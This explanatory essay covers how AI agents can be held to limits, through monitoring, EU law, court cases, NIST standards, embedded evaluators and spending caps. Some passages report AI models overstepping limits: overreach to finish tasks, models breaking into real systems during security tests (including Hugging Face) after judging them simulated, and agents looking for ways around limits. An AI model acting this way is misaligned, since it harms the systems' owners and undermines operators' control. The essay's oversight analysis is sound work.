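Monitoring actual use avoids the problem of artificial situations. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain kinds of overreach, aimed at finishing the user's task, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can involve many. If each completion carried an independent 0.01% risk, a task with 1,000 completions would have a 9.5% chance of at least one lapse. The true figure could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and lapses probably cluster in a few difficult tasks. It could also be higher if the monitor misses some, as Anthropic's monitor largely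 did when it reviewed the Mythos 5 incident.

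## Who could hold an AI agent to its limits?

The company that deploys an AI agent is usually best placed to hold it to its limits, because it knows what the agent is for and controls the data and tools it can use. The model's developer can block a harmful use for all its customers at once, but often cannot tell what each customer is using the model for. In Autopilot's case, Tesla wrote the manual, built the software and had the data to tell what kind of road a car was on. With agents, several companies usually share those roles, and courts have barely begun to decide which of them is responsible.

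### What each party can see and stop

The online shop's refund agent shows how the roles divide. Suppose the shop rents the model from a developer, whose servers receive every request, and a payment company carries out the refunds.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests and replies on its servers | A request, an account or a type of behaviour | The shop's own rules and records |
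| Deployer (the shop) | The full record of each case | Any action, by removing a permission or switching the agent off | Mistakes that fit the rules, such as paying for a faked photograph |
| User (the shop's staff) | What the agent shows them | The task in front of them | Steps that happen too fast to follow |
| Service owner (the payment company) | The instructions it receives | Its own transactions | Why the agent sent them |
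| Auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Nothing directly | Changes after the audit |
| Regulator | Reports, and documents it can demand | Sales or uses, where the law gives it that power | Failures that nobody reports |
| Court | Evidence from the parties | Whatever it forbids in an order | Disputes that nobody brings |

The shop has less control once its agent deals with agents that other people run. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. If a customer's agent starts sending the shop false claims, the shop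 can refuse them, but it cannot correct that agent or see its instructions. The report also identifies risks that no existing party is in a position to deal with.

### Usage policies and owner's manuals

A usage policy is a developer's list of things that customers must not do with its models. If the model will still do something the policy forbids, the policy resembles Autopilot's manual, which limited the roads on which drivers should use the system, although the software did not enforce those limits. Customers may never read the policy, and a developer that relies on it can act only after a breach, for example by closing the account.

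Developers can reply that the maker of a general tool cannot know each deployment. Tesla's software could use a map to check which road the car was on, but a developer has no similar way to check whether someone asking about a company's security weaknesses works for that company. An instruction to refund $40 may be correct at one shop and break the rules at another. Blocking every request that someone might misuse would also block people with good reasons to make it.

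The reply is convincing for limits that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as the shop's $50 cap, because only the shop can set and check them. The reply is much weaker when the forbidden use is visible in the request or in the agent's actions. Developers already block some hacking requests, for example. A developer that can recognise a use well enough to block it is in much the same position as Tesla was with its road data.

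A developer could also learn more than it now knows by asking customers to declare what an agent is for before giving the agent access to risky functions. It could also supply spending caps for each deployer to set. Neither is possible once the developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can then run a copy that the developer can't see or switch off.

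### Purpose and misuse in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most duties on a system's provider, the company that puts it on the market, and some on its deployer. Many of its rules start from the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies, including the context and conditions. This is close to a declared operating domain, except that sales material also helps define it. A provider that advertises an agent for almost any job would therefore find it harder to rely on narrower wording in the instructions.

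"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. They must first reduce the risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, and address the rest through other controls and information for users, so a warning alone would not be enough if the provider could feasibly have designed the system to block the misuse.

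In July 2026, the EU added a ban that applies the same idea to a single type of misuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from selling systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems made for other purposes if they foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. These precautions can include usage restrictions, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. But they must demonstrably prevent the misuse or make it sufficiently unlikely, so a usage policy that people routinely ignored would probably not be enough. The provider must also respond to misuse that it observes or learns about, although what counts as a reasonable response depends partly on whether it released the model openly.

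A deployer that changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. If the shop used a general assistant to rank job applicants, it would make the system high-risk and take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to share information and help the shop comply, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not make the system high-risk.

This arrangement puts the main burden on the company that knows about the new use. It also gives a written prohibition legal force even if the software doesn't enforce it. A developer can therefore reduce its duties by adding a sentence to its terms, which costs much less than building a safeguard.

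A model that can write software, answer customers and assess loans has no single intended purpose to test, so the Act instead regulates general-purpose models according to what they can do. Their developers must document each model and give companies that build on it the information they need. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than a certain amount of computation.

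Probably neither set of rules would make the shop enforce the refund agent's $50 limit. The model's developer would have duties, but the high-risk rules would not apply to the shop because handling refunds is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses.

Those rules do not yet apply to anyone, because the July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The table combines the unchanged dates from the Act's original *Article 113* with the new dates from *Artificial Intelligence*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), and from the law firm VdA. ComplexDiscovery reported that the amendment did not change when the AI Office's full enforcement role starts.

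| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Full enforcement role for the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers' duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

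### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website's owner can also set limits, and an American court has had to decide whether anti-hacking law supports them. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon complained that the assistant broke its terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent, and sued under the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and a similar California law.

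On 9 March 2026, a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The court found that an agent may break the law by using someone's account on a website that prohibits agents, even with that person's permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August. Its decision depended on how the assistant worked, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts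 Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two anti-hacking laws, and left open claims based on contracts or negligence. The ruling also allows Amazon to enforce its terms of service against its own users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal risk those users now face. The ruling puts responsibility on the person who gave the instruction, as does Tesla's view that the driver decides where Autopilot may run. That person may know little about how the system works.

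There are good reasons not to let website owners decide everything. Goldman points out that owners need to keep out hostile traffic, but will claim more control than they need if the law backs them. Amazon could use that control to protect its own business as well as its customers. The court thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology, and it found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

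Perplexity's assistant was doing what its users had asked, so the case does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. The CFAA applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a system that neither its user nor its developer meant it to enter, perhaps nobody has broken that law, although the victim could still sue for negligence.

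The court also suggested that an AI company might count as the one accessing a website if it had more control over the agent, or if its servers contacted the site directly. A developer that closely controls its agent may be better able to keep it within limits, but could therefore be more exposed to a lawsuit than one that leaves everything to the user.

A company that deploys a system is less able to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had misinformed the passenger about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a customer could make a similar argument if the shop's agent wrongly promised them a $120 refund.

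### Voluntary standards in the United States

American federal work on limiting agents is mostly voluntary and at an early stage. In January, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February, it set up an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on how to establish an agent's identity (NIST, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a related project on defining and enforcing an agent's permissions, which may lead to a demonstration using existing standards. The firm notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what supervisors expect and what organisations require from suppliers. By late October, NIST staff had moved on to design principles. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discusses these.

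A common standard for identity and permissions would help service owners most. The payment company could check that a refund instruction came from the shop's agent and that the shop had capped the agent's refunds at $50. Amazon could tell whether an order came from a customer or the customer's agent. The standard would not stop the agent from paying the claim with the faked photograph, because the agent has permission to pay it.

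NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It advises companies to give an agent only the access its task requires, state the limits of that task clearly, and restrict network access to an approved list where possible. It also advises them to expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors often. Anthropic's hacking exercises lacked both a list of permitted targets and a working block on internet access.

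The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the operator's limits on its task or people's ability to oversee it. The limits can be implicit, and the definition covers unauthorised payments and messages as well as hacking. But it excludes actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions, and it would leave out most cases in which an agent does a permitted job badly. A count of control incidents might therefore never include an agent's equivalent of the Tempe crash.

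It is also unsettled who should do what after an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST (2026) is also taking comments until 18 December on a draft classification of attacks on agents.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

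Outside assessors used to see mainly what a developer chose to show them for a particular review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it received: five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. OpenAI had given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4.

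Anthropic and OpenAI both gave assessors more access in late 2026. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee can | Material within a scope agreed with each organisation |
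| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own findings, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| What the company may redact | Narrowly defined passages | Confidential information |

Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. In November, METR published an assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry. But readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would most want to check it. This is still better than Tesla's redacted crash reports, because an outside organisation saw the evidence and published its own conclusion.

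Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Those supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, but METR can only report what it finds. METR also depends on the companies' cooperation. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and computing credits to run them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

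Embedded assessors are better placed to investigate a developer's own incidents, such as the break-ins during security tests, than to watch how customers use its models. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might need. An assessor at Anthropic could find out why a model ignored signs that its target was real, but would probably never see the shop's agent pay a refund for a vase that was not broken.

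## Can an open-ended agent have meaningful limits at all?

An agent that accepts almost any task can still have firm limits on what it does, such as how much it spends, whom it writes to and what it deletes. Limiting which tasks it takes on is much harder, because someone or something has to recognise the task before the limit can apply. Some AI developers expect the model's judgement to cover whatever the written limits leave out, but judgement is harder to inspect than a spending cap.

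### What makes a limit meaningful

A meaningful limit meets four conditions. People can state it in advance, precisely enough to agree on whether an action would break it. Compliance can be checked while the system is running. Enforcement doesn't depend on the system choosing to comply. People can test the limit by trying to make the system break it.

| Limit | Stated in advance? | Checked in operation? | Enforced independently? | Testable? |
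|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's manual: only roads with ramps | Yes, in one of two wordings | No, although the car had map data | No | Nothing to test |
| BlueCruise: hands-free only on mapped highways | Yes | Yes, by position | Yes, the software refuses elsewhere | Yes, by driving off the map |
| An agent's instructions: discuss only cooking | Roughly | Only by the model itself | No | Only by sampling its answers |
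| A payment tool: nothing over $50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trying to pay $51 |

A system can stay within a meaningful limit and still be dangerous. Uber's test car was on its mapped route when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

### Too many situations to list

The case against meaningful limits starts with the number of combinations a company would have to test. Suppose it describes an agent's domain using eight attributes, such as its data, tools and counterparties, and each attribute can take five values. That gives 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Testing each one for a minute, day and night, would take about nine months.

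Those combinations describe only the starting conditions. If the agent then takes ten steps and can choose from 20 tools at each, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. Running all of them at a thousand per second would take more than 300 years, and that count doesn't include the different inputs the agent could enter into each tool.

Cars also meet more combinations of weather, light, road and traffic than anyone could test, so these numbers don't settle the question. Testers instead group situations that should produce the same behaviour and try one from each group. They can also choose tests so that any two values from different attributes appear together at least once. Eight attributes with five values each produce 700 such pairs, which a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover.

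Agents make this kind of sampling less reliable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them that agents weaken. In one scenario, an agent proposes two changes to a military plan: moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and reassigning the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who groups actions by type would count both as reassigning a unit, and might test only the harmless one.

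An agent may also choose its own sources as it works, so testers cannot fix all its inputs beforehand. Text it retrieves may contain instructions that it mistakes for its user's. If it keeps a memory between sessions, its behaviour can change while the software version stays the same, and people may not notice that the old test results no longer apply.

Richard and colleagues consider driving domains "relatively statable in advance", because makers can describe them by weather, class of road and speed. A battlefield is harder to describe, partly because an opponent is trying to create situations that the description leaves out. The researchers inferred most of these difficulties from how agents work and didn't test any of them. Military command is also an extreme case, though companies face a similar problem from fraudsters on a smaller scale. Descriptions of driving domains leave things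 out too, as Waymo's trouble with floods and closed lanes showed, so the difference is one of degree.

Checking whether a task falls within an agent's limits is difficult too. A car can measure its speed and look up its position, but an agent has no instrument for identifying what kind of task someone has given it. A florist and a stalker might ask for the same person's address in the same words. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what the user will do with its output.

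The model can guess, but if it misunderstands a request, it may also fail to notice that the request was outside its domain.

Developers also sell general agents on their breadth. Reid and colleagues point out that self-driving cars and chess programs are agents too, but that agents built on language models are general-purpose. If a developer restricts such an agent to 50 listed tasks, customers lose the unlisted ones, which may be the tasks they wanted a general agent for. Tesla had a similar reason to give Full Self-Driving a wide domain, but even in a wide domain the car performs only one task, driving.

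### Limits on effects instead of tasks

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what an agent can change, whatever task it is working on. Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices through a tool that sends at most $5,000 a day in total to bank accounts the company has never paid. The agent could reach a payment through any of trillions of sequences of actions, but each payment has to pass the same check. The tester has to show that the check works and that the agent has no other way to pay, which is a much smaller job than predicting everything the agent might do.

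*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents by their reach, from working only with supplied text to making changes that are hard to undo. The invoice examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work with text that someone supplies | Summarise an invoice |
| 2 | Use safe local tools with no outside access | Check the arithmetic |
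| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Look up the purchase order |
| 4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo | Prepare a payment for a clerk to release |
| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo | Pay the supplier |

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a clerk's approval does not make a payment any easier to recover. They also argue that an agent working with less supervision should have less reach, because people have fewer chances to correct it. For example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard could run almost unsupervised, because it cannot change any official record. Safin and Balta illustrate their framework with two worked examples from the public sector but did not measure whether it reduces failures.

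Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Assured Autonomy*, also a conceptual paper, which draws on operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex organisations. They distinguish semantic constraints, which concern the content of a model's output, from structural constraints, such as capacity limits, which must hold throughout an operation. An instruction not to pay suspicious invoices is closer to the first kind, and a daily spending limit to the second. Dai and colleagues argue that agents need more structure as they gain autonomy, and that "prompts are not enforceable constraints".

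A limit on effects can also be set for each task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that an agent and its user should agree on which tools it may use, the maximum cost and the latest time it may finish. When time runs out, a timer stops the agent until someone confirms a new scope. Any other agents it uses must keep to the same limits. In one example, a model arranging a business trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks for confirmation before booking anything. The Spec describes intended behaviour, so by itself it relies on the model to comply. But OpenAI wanted a structured record of the scope so that a platform could enforce it, and software can easily check cost and time.

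Limits on effects leave some gaps. An agent can buy, publish and delete things through a single tool, such as a web browser, so the company may have to put the limit somewhere else, like at its bank or on its network. Some harms are also hard for software to detect. Bad medical advice is only text, and an agent can reveal a secret in an ordinary email to an approved recipient.

Richard and colleagues caution that a goal in ordinary language is less specific than a provable property. Software checks on an agent's actions are therefore better suited to enforcing an outer boundary than to deciding whether the agent is doing its whole job correctly.

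### General models in narrow products

A developer can also limit tasks by putting a general model inside a narrow product. In OpenAI's examples from 2025, an assistant in a recipe app declines to discuss sports news, and a car-sales agent refuses to sell a car for $1. This protection is weak because it relies on the model to recognise and refuse such requests. In *OffTopicEval*, models often answered unrelated questions that testers had disguised as part of the job.

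The rest of the product can provide a stronger limit. A recipe assistant with no access to email or money can do little harm by talking about football. The car dealer's ordering system can reject any price below the catalogue price, even if the agent has promised it, although the customer might then complain.

This partly answers the argument about breadth. A developer can sell the same general model for many purposes, while each company that uses it gives its agent only the access its own purpose requires. Limiting access this way doesn't help with a personal assistant that customers buy to handle their email, money and travel together, because that product needs broad access to work as promised.

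### The comparison with professional licences

Licensed professionals are general agents who already work within limits. A surgeon may be able to draft a contract or give investment advice, but a medical licence covers only medicine. Licensing authorities test candidates and reserve certain acts, such as prescribing some drugs, for people with the right qualification, without listing every task a surgeon might face. A hospital may also decide which operations each surgeon can perform there.

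Some of this would work for agents. A pharmacist can refuse a prescription from someone who isn't authorized to write it, so the limit on who can prescribe doesn't depend only on the prescriber's honesty. A bank could likewise check that an agent is authorized to make a payment before sending the money.

Passing an examination is weaker evidence of ability for an agent than for a person. An examiner tests a small part of what a candidate knows and assumes that someone who passes can handle related cases. That assumption is less reliable for language-model agents, whose abilities Reid and colleagues describe as "jagged", or very strong in some areas and weak in others. Reid and colleagues expect agents to do best in software development, where errors show up quickly, and to struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to check the work.

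A professional who breaks the rules can lose a licence and an income, whereas any penalty for an agent's mistakes falls on a company or a user. Many copies of a model can also share the same fault, and the developer can replace the model overnight. A licence for an agent would therefore have to lapse when the agent's version or job changed, as would the profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose for finance.

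A licence also leaves a lot to the professional's judgement. A family doctor has to decide when a case needs a specialist, and no pharmacist or computer system checks most of those decisions. Agents doing similarly open-ended work will also need some judgement about when to stop or ask for help.

### Judgement where instructions run out

OpenAI gave judgement a larger role when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

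OpenAI keeps limits on its models rather than relying on judgement alone. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), and OpenAI keeps firm limits only where it thinks people need protection.

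The argument for judgement is that people cannot write instructions for every case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody fully anticipated. But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. OpenAI prefers that the model point out what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

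KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. New bank details can be a sign of fraud, which an agent simply told to pay every invoice would miss. But once someone has thought of this case, a company can write a rule for it, since software can also compare bank details. Judgement matters most in cases nobody has thought of, such as an invoice for cleaning an office that the company closed last month.

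Anthropic relies more heavily on judgement. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the company explains its intentions and reasons to the model at length. Mowshowitz contrasts that document's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as their documents describe.

The main objection is that nobody can inspect judgement the way they can inspect a limit. An auditor can read the rule about new bank accounts, try to send $5,001 and see whether the tool refuses. To assess the agent's judgement, the auditor has to watch it in many situations and hope that the next one is similar. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI explained that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may learn to give right answers for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting.

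OpenAI also argued in March that ambiguity causes more problems as models act more independently. It wanted a Spec that outsiders could use to predict a model's behaviour and testers could use to design evaluations. The company has published a set of test scenarios based on the Spec, so judgement is partly open to inspection. But the scenarios are only a sample, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

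Some of the break-ins during security tests in 2026 happened partly because models judged that real systems were simulated or part of the exercise. Under OpenAI's Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if it appears to be in a test. The 2025 version already had a similar rule before OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, so a written rule was not enough to prevent the break-in.

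The company has reason to want both good judgement and enforced limits, because they protect against different losses. Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day, averaging $500 each, and wrongly pays one in 1,000. Those mistakes would cost the company about $100 a day on average, and better judgement would reduce that. If a fraudster found wording that fooled the agent every time, the cap would still limit losses through new accounts to $5,000 a day. Without it, they could be much larger.

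### The trade between scope and usefulness

Safin and Balta warn that an agent with very tight constraints may have almost no practical benefit. If a clerk spends one minute approving each of the day's 200 invoices, the work takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the agent may save little time. Checking only unusually large payments and payments to new accounts, perhaps ten a day, would take the clerk ten minutes.

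Tightening an agent's scope so that a clerk must approve every invoice can weaken supervision. OpenAI warned in its 2025 Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. A clerk who has approved 180 correct invoices in a row is in much the same position as a driver supervising a car that usually works. A clerk who checks ten invoices carefully may catch more fraud than one who hurries through 200.

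A company can often choose between giving an agent wide reach under close supervision and giving it narrow reach with little supervision. It gets the most value from an agent with both wide reach and little supervision, such as one that completes a whole procurement process and updates official records at every step. Safin and Balta consider this the hardest kind to deploy, because of technical weaknesses as well as legal requirements. Fully open-ended agents are meant to work in much the same way.

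The same trade-off affects what a developer can credibly claim. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented evidence does not support broad claims about how an agent-based system will behave. If testing methods mature, it could support narrower claims, such as that an agent is suitable for one role under stated conditions. The maker of the invoice agent could show that its payment tool enforces the $5,000 limit, but could not show in the same way that the agent is safe for every kind of office work.

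### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

In some respects, the comparison with cars makes agents look easier to limit than they are. A car that handles a road at 60 km/h will probably also handle it at 55 km/h, so a tester who tries one speed learns a lot about nearby speeds. But two tasks for an agent can look almost identical and have very different consequences, as with the two military units. A car is also in one place at a time, while copies of an agent can repeat the same mistake in thousands of accounts at once.

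A car's basic controls stay the same during a trip, but Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may acquire new tools or start using other agents after testing, so the certified list of what it can reach goes out of date. Unlike a car, an agent may also look for a way around its limits, as OpenAI's models did.

In other respects, agents are easier to limit than cars. Uber could not control who stepped in front of its car, but a company can decide who may send invoices to its agent and which websites the agent may visit, and block everything else by default.

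A company can also delay many of an agent's actions until someone checks them. A bank transfer can often wait an hour, but a car approaching a pedestrian has to brake within seconds. Software can record each tool call the agent makes so that testers can replay them, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. Richard and colleagues caution that such a replay reproduces only the recorded interactions, not the whole system in use.

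These advantages depend on how the company sets up the agent. If the company just gives the agent an employee's login, the agent may be able to do everything that employee can, at any hour and much faster, with no separate limit on payments or messages.
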